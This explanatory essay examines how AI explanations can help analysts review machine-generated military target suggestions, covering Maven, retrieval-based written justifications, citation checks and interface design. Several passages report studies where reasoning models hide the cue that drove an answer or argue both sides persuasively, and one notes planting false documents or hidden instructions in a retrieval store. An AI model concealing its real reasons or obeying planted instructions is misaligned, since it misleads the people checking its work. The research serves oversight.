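Rudin concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to read, instead of explaining complicated ones afterwards. The three-feature model is this simple, so an analyst or lawyer can see every weight and ask why an old database entry should count for more than a wall. The explanation is faithful because the formula people read is the one that calculates the score.

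Images need an extra step, since no one can read a sum over a million pixels. A concept bottleneck model first uses a network to identify named features, or concepts, such as "two engines" and "swept wings", and then bases its answer on those alone. If an analyst sees four engines, they can correct the entry, and the software recalculates the score. The weak point is the first step, where the network might identify engines from the tarmac around the aircraft. *SL-CBM* (2026) tests for this by comparing the image area used to identify each concept with an outline of the concept's actual location.

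Haufe and colleagues object that simple models have the same fault as the explanations. The thermal model consisted of one subtraction, and its weights would still mislead anyone who didn't know that warm air heats roofs. They accept that a model with few features leaves less to investigate. That seems a good enough reason to prefer readable models for the last step of target generation, where software combines a few facts about a building. Recognising a vehicle in a radar image will probably still require a network that nobody can read.

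### Whether operators need an explanation at all

Wood argues that explanations help engineers who build a system or find out why it failed, but are much less useful to those who deploy it. A short explanation will leave out subtle factors, and a long one takes more time and technical knowledge than soldiers have. They need to predict when the system will go wrong, and they learn to do that by training with it. Wood compares this to handling a dog. He can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, and a stranger with a written description of all six would still be worse at telling them apart.

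He also fears that armies could treat explainability as a formality, and so give systems to people who barely know how those systems work. His example is the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. He writes that fully explainable computers would have made no difference, because the failure lay in how the crew worked with the machine and with each other.

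Shaya's results lend some support to the idea that testing matters more. A vehicle's radar image changes with the angle at which the radar looks down. In one test, a network had reference images of most vehicles at the test angle, but images of a few only from distant angles. In the worst case, it identified those few correctly 9 per cent of the time. It usually mistook them for vehicles it did have at that angle. A heat map might well centre on the vehicle and look fine. Shaya proposes sending a case to an analyst when the nearest reference image is too far from the angle of the new one, which requires no explanation of the network.

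Wood's analogy works less well for target suggestions. A dog's handler sees every day whether he read the dog correctly, while an analyst who approves a building as a target may never find out. Wood also writes mainly about weapons used during an engagement. An analyst working through a list of fixed buildings has more time, in theory, and a duty to examine each one. The Vincennes is an awkward example too, because a poor interface contributed to the failure. The ship's system had recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them. Showing that fact clearly might have helped more than any explanation of the software's reasoning.

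Another objection is that the alternative to a machine is a person, and people are poor at explaining themselves. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) describes an experiment in which students memorised pairs of words. Those who had seen "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent, but they explained that they liked the box or that their mothers used it. In another, people chose the more attractive of two women in photographs and then had to justify their choice. When the researcher had secretly swapped the pictures, only a quarter of people noticed, and the rest readily gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

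Kovite concludes that software might eventually explain its decisions better than people can, which would be a reason for armies to keep asking machines for explanations. She gives the example of a driver who ignores the navigation system and ends up in a traffic jam. With an explanation, the driver could have judged whether the system was missing something or had information the driver lacked.

The sanity checks show that explanations from software can also be invented after the fact. Engineers can rerun a network a thousand times with one input changed, which nobody can do with an officer, though an officer can be questioned and punished. In *On Explainable AI Solutions for Targeting in Cyber Military Operations*, Maathuis argues that the teams who share the work of targeting, and who have to justify their choices to one another, also need models whose workings they can justify, for the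 sake of control, trust and accountability. Her paper covers only cyber operations, but the same applies to the officer and the lawyers who review the workshop.

Today's methods are still not dependable. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support*, which describes a project partly funded by the US Air Force, current explanation techniques "tend to be untrustworthy".

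However, testing cannot show which individual buildings are civilian. If 100 buildings each score a well-calibrated 38 per cent, about 62 of them are civilian, and the analyst has to look at each building to find out which. The attribution at least gives her a reason to start with the listing. If some of the entries are ten years old, she can recheck those buildings first.

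## Written reasons produced by language models

Operators need some training to read a feature attribution such as +1.8 for a listing, but not to read a paragraph of reasons. A language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, can write such a paragraph for every building in the queue. It can make the lorries, the phone call and the old database entry read like a colleague's assessment. Daitzman warns in *When a Guess Becomes a Target* that such fluency can make a guess look like a judgement and old data look like a sound summary.

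### What language models do in Maven

Officials say that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). It would take 25,000 people, each reading for eight hours a day at two minutes a page, to read that much. CSIS notes that Palantir's documentation lists generative AI as one of Maven's six basic capabilities.

Accounts differ on what the models do with all this text. Reece (2026) quotes a Washington Post passage on his blog in which two unnamed people said that, as the US planned its attack on Iran, Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations.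 Several other articles, such as The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), repeat the Post's reporting and so add no separate evidence.

The New York Times gave a narrower account in March, reporting that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, also denies that AI picks the targets.

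Both accounts could describe the same activity. The narrower description is fair if analysts reject most of the points of interest, but if they approve nearly all of them, the model is in practice choosing targets. Ranking also matters, because analysts may never see a building ranked 700th.

There is less evidence that language models draft justifications. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reprints a BBC report in which a source who had seen a Palantir demonstration said officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reports, citing the Guardian, that Palantir's system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. Neither report establishes that Claude wrote the justification for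 any particular attack. But the officer who approves the workshop would read roughly this kind of one-page brief, so a model that drafts it is writing his reasons for approval.

### The models in use by December 2026

On 27 February, the day before the Iran war began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. In September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources said the department was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran. Michael and the BBC's sources could both be right if the remaining users worked outside Maven. On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude.

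On 11 October Sankar said that the department now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can run on their own computers. This seems to be the latest public list as of December, and it doesn't include model versions. Stan (2026) adds in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that users who build AI applications choose the model themselves. Michael said that Maven users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either, but he didn't say which model made the fewest mistakes.

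Two analysts could therefore ask about the same workshop and get reasons from different models. An error rate measured on one model doesn't apply to the other, so each written reason should include the name and version of the model that produced it. Without that record, even the supplier may be unable to reconstruct what happened. According to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, the head of Anthropic said in June that he didn't know whether the military had used Claude in the Minab strike.

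### How software writes a reason

A common design starts with retrieval. The software cuts the army's documents into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way and looks for the closest matches, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the list for the question and d the list for a passage. Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the question "is the workshop a militia depot?" becomes (2, 1) and the old database entry becomes (3, 1), their similarity is 7/√50, or 0.99. A bakery's business licence at (1, 3) scores 5/√50, or 0.71. If the film report, the phone call and the informant's statement also score above 0.71, and the software passes on only the four best matches, the language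 model never receives the licence, because the question's wording gave this evidence against a depot a lower score.

The model then receives the question, the four passages and an instruction to give reasons with sources. From all the text so far, it calculates how likely each word or part of a word is to come next, adds one of the more likely ones, and repeats this until the paragraph is complete. Training can make the model more likely to write sentences that match the passages, but no step in this process checks a finished sentence against its source.

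A language model may cite a source by number as it writes a sentence, or another program may search afterwards for the passage that best fits the sentence. The second method can attach a real document to a claim that the model got from somewhere else, such as a pattern in its training data.

A language model may also write the whole reason after the decision has been made. Suppose a scoring model has already put the workshop in the queue, and the software asks a language model why the building is probably a depot. The question already states the conclusion, and the language model has no access to the weights behind the score, so it can only write what a person might plausibly say in favour of that conclusion. Such a justification would be unfaithful even if every sentence in it were true. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns of fabricated justifications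 in its report on AI for military decision-making.

### Existence, support and influence

An analyst can ask whether a cited document exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and whether it influenced the target suggestion. A paragraph can do well on one of these tests and fail another.

The easiest check is whether a cited document exists. Language models working from memory sometimes invent references, but a simple lookup catches these if the software accepts only documents from the army's own store.

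To check support, a person or another program has to compare the sentence with the cited passage. Researchers usually report citation precision, the share of citations that support their sentences, and citation recall, the share of sentences that their citations fully support. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues at Stanford had people check the answers of four search engines that used language models. About three-quarters of the citations supported their sentences, but only about half of the sentences had full support. Those systems are long out of date, and today's models may well do much better. But even a newer figure from web searches wouldn't transfer to Maven, whose users work with intercepted calls, translated statements and reports full of abbreviations. No citation accuracy figure for Maven seems to be public.

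To test what influenced a ranking, engineers have to change the input and run the system again, several times because the output varies. Suppose a language model ranks 100 buildings and puts the workshop in the top ten in 18 of 20 runs. Removing the phone call from the input leaves that count at 18, but removing the database entry instead lowers it to five. If the written reason relies on the call and leaves out the entry, it misrepresents how the model ranked the workshop, even if every citation is accurate.

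Removing one document at a time can miss documents that affect the ranking. If the informant's statement and the database entry are each enough to put the building near the top, removing only one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Engineers would also have to remove them together. With 20 documents there are more than a million combinations, so engineers would have to test a sample, as programs do when estimating Shapley values.

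It is also important to test the suggestion itself, because the analyst wants to know what influenced it. Deleting the phone call may change the written explanation a great deal but leave the building's rank the same. That would show that the call influenced the explanation, but not that it influenced the suggestion.

None of these tests would have protected the school in Minab, because the outdated database entry could have passed all three.

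### Experiments on stated reasoning

Some newer models, called reasoning models, write out intermediate steps before they answer. If those steps determined the answer, an operator could read them instead of a justification written afterwards. Researchers have tested whether the steps determine the answer by adding something to the question that they know will affect the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic gave its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hints included a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer after the hint was added, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. In most cases it didn't. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer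 on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so an operator shouldn't take detail as a sign that an explanation is honest.

Like the hint in the metadata, a military label in a target database could determine the model's answer even if the written steps refer only to lorries and walls.

The hints were artificial, but in 2025 a team led by Iván Arcuschin tested models with ordinary questions. The team asked in separate conversations whether X was larger than Y and whether Y was larger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate ranged from 13 per cent of question pairs for one small model to well under 1 per cent for the best reasoning models. An army could test its own software in the same way by asking in one run why the workshop is a depot and in another why it is a bakery. If both paragraphs are equally persuasive, the analyst can learn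 little from either.

Some evidence does favour written steps. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment in 2025 with hints that a model could use only after working something out, and the models nearly always showed that work. This suggests that a complicated inference, such as matching three movements to a supply route, will probably appear in the written steps, but that a very simple cue, such as a database label, can affect the answer without appearing there.

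Newer models may not be easier to check. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that reasoning was harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI supplies the Pentagon, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone uses Astra in Maven. Suppliers also often show users only a summary of the reasoning steps, which is itself generated text that needs checking.

### An invented paragraph, sentence by sentence

Suppose the software gives the analyst a seven-sentence paragraph about the workshop and cites its four records. The table compares each sentence with those records.

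| Sentence | Source cited | Status | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lorries entered the yard on three nights last week. | Drone film | Sourced | The film shows this |
| 2. An intercepted call confirms that the militia uses the garage. | Phone call | Unsupported | An unknown man mentions "the garage", and software matched it to this address |
| 3. An informant reports that a militia repairs pick-ups there. | Informant's statement | Sourced | He said so, and the report is graded C3 |
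| 4. The building has been a militia depot for four years. | Database entry | Unsupported | An analyst recorded a depot four years ago |
| 5. The night traffic suggests deliveries of weapons. | None | Inferred | Deliveries of flour would look the same |
| 6. There is no sign of civilian use. | None | Unsupported | Nobody searched for any |
| 7. The building is very likely an active depot. | None | Inferred | This depends mainly on sentences 2, 4, 5 and 6 |

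All four cited documents exist. Two of the four citations support their sentences, so citation precision is 50 per cent. Two of the seven sentences have full support, so citation recall is about 29 per cent.

The errors are small changes of wording. "Confirms" turns a possible match into a fact, and "for four years" turns an old observation into continuous use. Sentence 3 passes because it begins with "an informant reports". Without those words, it would present as fact a claim the army has heard only from one man of middling reliability. Sentence 5 is a legitimate inference if it is labelled as one. Analysts routinely make such inferences, and an interface that banned them would be of little use.

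Sentence 6 is the most dangerous because a reviewer assessing harm to civilians might rely on it. It should cite a search, but no search took place, and there is a flat upstairs.

A corrected paragraph would give the same evidence: lorries came on three nights, one informant reports militia repairs, an unidentified caller mentioned a garage that may be this one, the only record of a depot is four years old, and nobody has looked for civilian use. Few officers would conclude "very likely" from this version.

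### Marking sentences on the screen

An interface could show sourced sentences in ordinary type, underline inferences, and put unsupported sentences on a grey background with the reason beside them. Clicking a sourced sentence should open the exact passage next to it, with its date and reliability grade, rather than a summary of the document. The analyst would see "militia depot" in sentence 4 beside a four-year-old date and probably notice the problem within seconds. The screen should also list the sentences each inference depends on. If she rejects sentences 2 and 4, the software should mark the conclusion as no longer supported until someone revises it.

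The result of an influence test belongs on a separate line, such as "without the database entry, this building usually drops out of the top ten". Mixing it with the source marks would suggest that a well-sourced sentence explains the ranking.

The marks also have to stay with the text when someone copies it into a brief. Otherwise the officer reads seven confident sentences without seeing the analyst's doubts.

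With several hundred targets a day, software will do most of the marking of unsupported sentences. Suppose a system writes 340 paragraphs of seven sentences each, or 2,380 sentences, and one in ten is unsupported. A checking program that catches 90 per cent of the 238 unsupported sentences and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others would raise about 214 correct flags and 107 false ones. It would miss about 24 unsupported sentences, and readers could be more likely to trust those than if there were no checker, because they are unmarked.

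Using the same language model to write and check reasons is risky because a model that misreads an abbreviation while writing will probably misread it again while checking. Clubic reports that Palantir has added AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, to check a stage of the targeting process that Palantir doesn't manage. The rate at which those agents miss errors isn't public. People could estimate it by checking a random sample of sentences, including ones the agents had passed, against the original documents.

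People also need time to look at the marks. Sankar says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. That is about 14 seconds per strike. Other people may review the targets separately, but the planner would hardly have time to read the seven sentences, let alone open a source.

### A proposal from Brazil

Requiring a source for every recommendation at least gives designers a clear rule. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for the Brazilian armed forces in which a coordinating program divides an officer's request among specialised agents, which search databases, sensor feeds and reports. As a basic requirement, each recommendation must come with a justification traceable to the data sources consulted, so that the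 officer can accept or reject it. A person must approve anything that would affect operations or weapons.

The team proposes to test a prototype in a simulated exercise and measure traceability as the share of recommendations with a complete chain of evidence to their sources. This share is easy to calculate, but the paragraph about the workshop could pass if "complete" means only that every recommendation links to real documents. To be useful, the measure would have to count sentences instead of whole recommendations and check that the sources both exist and support each sentence. Even then, it wouldn't test which sources influenced a recommendation, because "data sources consulted" covers everything the agents opened, whether or not it affected the result.

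Braga and colleagues would also record how often officers override the system, how long approval takes, and how well the system's recommendations match those of experts. For example, if experts rejected a fifth of the recommendations and officers overrode almost none, the justifications would not be helping officers find the errors. The design is still a concept, without a prototype or results.

Someone who can add a text to the store the software searches for passages can influence what the language model writes, through false information or hidden instructions. Braga and colleagues therefore also propose preventing material from less trustworthy sources from changing how an agent treats authenticated material. This matters more now that Maven takes in more open sources about civilian activity. A planted web page about the workshop would exist and would support the sentence that cites it,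 and it might well change the ranking, so the analyst would also need to see who published it and when.

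## How much explanation to put on the screen, and when

By now the workshop's file could hold four sources with dates and grades, a calibrated percentage, three feature attributions, a counterfactual and seven marked sentences. At ten seconds each, the analyst would need 2 minutes and 40 seconds to read these 16 items, before opening any of the sources. Reading that much for each of 340 suggestions a day would take about 15 hours. Designers therefore have to choose what she sees first, what she sees only if she asks, and what she sees only after forming her own view.

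### The US Army's three levels

The US Army Research Laboratory has an influential way of sorting this material. Chen, Boyce and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out a model for people who work with an agent, meaning software or a robot that plans and acts partly on its own. The model borrows from Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness. In that theory, a pilot first notices three enemy aircraft, then works out from their positions what they are trying to do, and then predicts whether they will attack. The Army's model asks the operator to take the same three steps with the software:

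| Level | What the operator learns about the software | Possible version for the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What it is doing: its goal, status and proposed action | It suggests the workshop as a possible depot |
| 2 | Why: its reasoning, constraints and trade-offs | The old listing and the night traffic raised the score |
| 3 | What it expects, and how uncertain that is | About 16 in 100 such suggestions prove right, and nobody has tested the detector in snow |

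An interface doesn't always need all three levels. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence research agency, notes that Chen and colleagues allow a shorter version, with only the proposed action and expected outcome, when time is scarce. That seems fine for steering a convoy around fog. For a target suggestion, it would remove the line telling the analyst that an old listing contributed to it. Even a screen with all three levels could name the listing without giving its age.

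### What happened when researchers added levels

Mercado and colleagues, in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), tested the model on people playing the operator of several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as an alternative. Each participant did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. Three of every eight recommendations were wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

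At the lowest level, participants saw only the plan. The middle level added the agent's reasons, in a text box and in a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The highest level also showed uncertainty, using see-through wedges and vehicle icons, along with sentences such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with the level of transparency, while workload and response time didn't. Bhaskara reports that participants correctly accepted good recommendations 87 per cent of the time when they saw the reasons, 11 points more than with the plan alone, and 89 per cent when they saw both reasons and uncertainty. Most of the improvement on this measure therefore came from adding the reasons.

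However, someone who accepts every recommendation will have the highest rate of correct acceptance, and the IDF's "complete match" has the same problem. For targeting, the rate of correct rejection matters more.

Participants also had a good chance of catching the errors. Before each mission they received four messages, two of them relevant, so they could compare the agent's reasons with information the agent had not taken into account. The analyst can't make that comparison if the report that the militia has left the workshop is filed under the workshop owner's name.

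Other tests suggest that extra information can make performance worse. Bhaskara reviewed five studies and found this effect in two, both led by Julia Wright. In one, participants chose routes for a team of soldiers, and the extra information was a bar graph of how each route would affect total resources. In the other, an agent recommended changes to a convoy's route. The middle level of information gave a reason, such as dense fog, and the highest level added how long ago the report had come in.

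That second result complicates the case for showing dates on a targeting screen. People seem to have been unsure what to make of the time of the report. The harm may have been limited, because on one measure, which combined correct acceptance and correct rejection, people did no worse at the highest level than at the middle one. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) frames the danger as complacency, which is close to automation bias. Designers should still show the date, but they could put its meaning beside it, such as "last observed four years ago; recheck before relying on this".

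Showing uncertainty has also had mixed effects. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a test of another interface for unmanned vehicles, it seemed to make the interface less pleasant to use, even as performance improved. Another study in Bhaskara's review found that showing reasons and predicted outcomes improved people's awareness of the situation, but not when the screen also showed uncertainty. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) report in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that adding uncertainty did not raise trust any further. That may not be a drawback in targeting, since a warning about uncertainty should not make people more trusting.

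Each level usually includes everything below it, so these experiments can't separate the effect of the kind of information from the effect of the amount. If performance drops at the top level, the information about uncertainty may have confused people, or the screen may have been too full. A better test would add information about uncertainty and remove something else of the same length. The tasks were also simulated journeys and searches in which the experimenters knew the right answer, so the percentages don't carry over to target suggestions. I expect the general finding that reasons help, and that each further addition needs its own test, to carry over.

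### Screens proposed for a submarine, a camp and a divided town

Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB have designed screens for three imagined missions. Operators have not tested the designs, but they show what a layered explanation could look like.

The submarine crew first sees a red box around the ambiguous fishing boat and a pop-up warning. The pop-up gives the confidence for each label and states that a wrong choice could harm the submarine or civilians. The heat maps appear only after the officer clicks "analyse", and the software logs the click. A side panel lists the boat's range, course and speed and runs two simulations. In one, the boat is a fishing boat and a collision rule applies, while in the other it is a warship and the same data indicate an attack.

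The warning depends on the model's confidence being low. On a hand-picked picture of a whaling ship, the classifier gave 28 per cent to "training ship" and 20 per cent to "patrol boat", close enough to call for human review. The warning would not have appeared for the Air Force program that had 90 per cent confidence but was right a quarter of the time.

The second design protects a military camp. An airborne sensor picks up a fast vehicle and a group of people, and a pop-up shows live pictures of each. Bars beside the pictures show how much speed, direction and the number of objects contributed to the threat analysis. When the officer clicks on the group, another pop-up shows high confidence that these are people but uncertainty about whether they are playing or running, with digging less likely. It also shows that they are too far away and that more information is needed. The officer turns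 two cameras on the scene, which reveal children in one place and armed men on a truck in the other. The software then recommends asking the local police to escort the children away, and stronger measures against the truck.

The most useful idea in the white paper is a screen that prompts for better evidence before it recommends anything. The officer can also postpone a decision or act on a radio message that the software doesn't have.

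New information blinks red until the officer clicks on it. The software logs the click as proof of awareness, even though someone with two alarms blinking will click just to stop the blinking. An investigator reading the log could mistake such a click for informed consent.

In the third design, an assistant reports to the operator in a chat window. An enemy armoured vehicle stops near a school, and the operator asks whether the vehicle is now an eligible target. The assistant refers to the standing procedures and answers no, because of the school. Meanwhile, a second assistant, tracking a convoy in another chat, reports that the convoy has passed certain coordinates and is now a valid target. The operator verifies this and approves.

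A chat interface is quick to learn, but it answers only the questions the operator thinks to ask. She asked about the vehicle by the school, but might not have asked whether anyone lives along the convoy's route. "Valid target" also reduces a legal judgement to two words. To check that judgement, she would need the rule, the facts the software matched to it, and the facts the software could not observe.

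### A summary first, with detail on request

Putting a summary on top saves time for everyone who doesn't need the rest, but whether people look further then depends largely on what the summary includes. An analyst who reads "four sources support this suggestion" has no reason to open anything, while one who reads "four sources, two possibly from the same informant, oldest four years old" does. A good summary therefore starts with the weakest part of the case.

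People who can choose how much explanation to see tend to ask for detail when a case looks difficult. The workshop looks easy because its database entry is tidy, so they may not ask. The screen should always show some facts, such as the date of the last observation.

Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 user studies and earlier surveys. According to those surveys, most explanations are still static. The most common functions in interactive ones let users ask for clarification or change an input and see what happens. By changing an input, the analyst could untick the database entry and see whether the workshop drops out of her queue. Within seconds, she would learn how much the suggestion depends on that entry.

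The US Coast Guard's command centre in Boston has helped to design screens of this kind for search and rescue. *Explainable AI Solutions for the U.S. Coast Guard Command Center* (Haque, Lapadula and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that transcribes a distress call, suggests entries for the official form and highlights the words in the transcript that led to each one. Staff can accept or correct each suggestion. The prototype also underlines words it may have transcribed wrongly, such as "no, ours" for a boat named No Oars.

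Staff liked that they could go straight to the source. One said that the label "suggested" gave confidence "that I can verify the options". Designers should treat such praise carefully, because a link can reassure people who never click on it. The team had built mock-ups, and a working version would be needed to measure how often staff open the source and how many errors they then correct.

### Evidence for and against

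Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that decision-support software should stop recommending decisions. He imagines two advisers. Bluster tells you what to do and then defends it, while Prudence asks what options you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against each. Miller calls software that works like Prudence "evaluative AI". Because it doesn't recommend an answer, he hopes people will neither follow it blindly nor dismiss it.

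The analyst might compare three possibilities for the workshop: an active depot, a former depot that now belongs to a bakery, and a bakery that was never a depot. This shows her which records help to tell them apart. If lorries come at night to 80 per cent of depots and 80 per cent of bakeries, three nights of film don't change the odds that the workshop is a depot rather than a bakery, even though the film would look like her best evidence on an ordinary screen.

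A search for depots won't fill the "against" column, however. In the retrieval example, a question about a depot ranked the old database entry above the bakery's licence. If the question "is it a bakery?" is represented as (1, 2), the two scores swap and the licence ranks first. Software should therefore run a separate search for each possibility, which triples the computing and the reading.

Two columns of equal length can also make a lopsided case look balanced. Each item needs its reliability grade, so that a rumour on one side doesn't cancel a clear photograph on the other. The queue itself is also a recommendation. Even if the screen is neutral, the analyst knows that software showed her the workshop because it resembled a depot. An army could weaken this hint by mixing in buildings that the software did not flag. Adding one for every ten suggestions would mean 34 extra reviews a day,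 and commanders would need some persuading to accept them.

### Before or after the operator's own judgement

An analyst who first sees a score of "87 per cent" may read everything afterwards as support for it. The interface could instead show her the sources, record her provisional view, and then reveal the score. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they get the machine's advice. At two minutes per building, it would take 11 hours and 20 minutes of analysts' time to handle 340 suggestions a day. The analyst may also defend her first answer out of pride, even when the score should change her mind.

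The screen should show the sources and their dates first, because they help the operator form a view. Feature attributions and counterfactuals explain a score, so they are of little use until she has seen the score and wants to know why it differs from her own estimate.

The Coast Guard staff raised the same point about timing when they asked Haque and colleagues to remove the live transcript during calls, to limit distraction and bias. After a call, the transcript let them check the form.

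Recording analysts' first view also lets the army see whether the score is changing their minds. If they call 30 of 100 buildings civilian before they see the score and only five afterwards, thorough checks on the 25 that changed would show whether the score had made their judgments more accurate.

### Different views for analyst, lawyer and commander

*How much understanding is sufficient?*, guidance from a British military ethics project, recommends defining the minimum that each role must know, from developers and operators to commanders and policymakers. In the workshop example, the analyst needs the original film and a way to search for what the software missed. The approving officer needs to see which claims the analyst relied on, which she doubted, and whether any came from the same source. The lawyer needs to see that there is a flat upstairs, what weapon and time are proposed for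 the strike, and what anyone has done to find out who lives in the flat. A commander with several hundred targets needs a few lines on each.

Separate views keep each screen short, but each view leaves something out, and people may not know what their colleagues can't see. In the Minab case, it is still unclear whether the lawyers saw the same alerts as the commanders. If the officer's page leaves out the analyst's doubt about the phone call, her work is wasted.

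All the views should therefore draw on one record, and each should show the date of the last observation, any unresolved objection, and any search nobody has carried out. The commander's few lines might read: "Possible depot. Last dated record four years old. Analyst disputes the phone call. Nobody has checked the flat." Clicking a line would open the lawyer's or the analyst's version.

### One screen for the workshop

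An analyst's screen built on these choices might look like this:

| Part of the screen | What it shows | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Possible militia depot; about 16 in 100 flags of this kind here were right | Start the review |
| For | Informant reports repairs (C3); unknown caller mentions "the garage" (F3); database lists a depot, four years ago (C2) | Open the source, or contest the claim |
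| Against | Bakery licence at this address | Open the source, or contest the claim |
| Fits either | Lorries on three nights (A2) | Open the film |
| Not known | Use of the yard by day; who lives in the flat | Ask for new collection |
| Score | Hidden until she records a first view | Reveal it, then untick inputs |
| Decision | Waiting for the analyst | Forward, hold, or reject with a reason |

She opens the phone call and hears a man say "the garage", but nothing connects him to this street. She contests the link to the address. The claim and any sentence that depends on it stay on the screen, marked as disputed for everyone. The software sends her objection to a named person in the unit that made the match, with a deadline. Without that step, it could end up like the 2019 note about the school.

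Contesting a claim leaves the suggestion open, since the other records might still justify it. She records "probably civilian" as her first view and asks for film taken in daylight. No screen design can remove the limit on filming. If drones can film 20 buildings a day, they can cover about 6 per cent of 340 suggestions. The screen should show her how long the wait is, and the workshop should stay on hold until the film arrives or someone with authority cancels the request and signs for it.

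The film shows a van being loaded with bread. She rejects the suggestion and picks the reason "civilian use, seen in new film." If she picks "not enough evidence" instead, the workshop should return to the queue as soon as a new report arrives. A rejection for civilian use should prevent the old database entry alone from bringing the building back, and should send a correction to whoever maintains that entry. The rejection also needs a date, because a building can change from a depot to a bakery or back.

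Rejecting a suggestion should take no more work than forwarding it. If a rejection takes a minute of typing and an approval takes one click, a tired analyst with 50 buildings left will lean towards approval without deciding to. The screen could ask her to select the two records that best justify her decision, whether she rejects or forwards. She would have had trouble choosing two for the workshop when she first saw it.

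## Whether explanations help operators reject wrong suggestions

The workshop screen is based on guesses about how people will behave. Researchers test such guesses by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. Most of these experiments gave paid volunteers harmless tasks, and the few that used military tasks barely tested explanations.

### What to count

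Researchers measure overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accept, and underreliance as the share of right ones that they reject. They need both, because an analyst who rejects everything has no overreliance at all. Suppose that software makes 100 suggestions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and analysts review them on three different screens:

| Screen | Right suggestions accepted (of 80) | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 20) | Agreement with software | Correct decisions |
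|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 | 10 | 74% | 74% |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 | 18 | 90% | 74% |
| Useful explanation | 70 | 4 | 74% | 86% |

The persuasive explanation raises agreement by 16 points, which a supplier could present as a gain in trust. But analysts make no more correct decisions than before, and they accept nearly all the wrong suggestions. The useful explanation does not change how often analysts agree with the system, but they make 12 more correct decisions in every 100.

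Another test is whether a person and a system together do better than either does alone, which researchers call complementary performance. In the example, the software alone is right 80 times. If analysts alone would be right 75 times, only the third screen passes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the human-AI teams in many earlier studies had failed this test, and that the studies had not drawn attention to it. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. An army might keep a person in that position for legal reasons, but her decisions would add more errors than they removed.

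Total accuracy also gives the same weight to bombing a bakery as to missing a depot. In the town where about 16 in 100 flags are right, a reviewer who accepts every right flag and half of the wrong ones forwards 58 of every 100 flagged buildings, and 42 of those 58 are civilian.

Many studies don't measure whether explanations help people reject wrong suggestions. An earlier review, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, found that questionnaires in user studies mainly cover transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. People can rate a persuasive interface highly on all five even if it doesn't help them spot errors.

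### When explanations persuade

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, had about 100 for each version of each task. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, others did the same with book reviews, and others answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The researchers picked items on which the AI was about as good as an ordinary person, so that each could correct the other. One group worked alone, while everyone else saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a test question.

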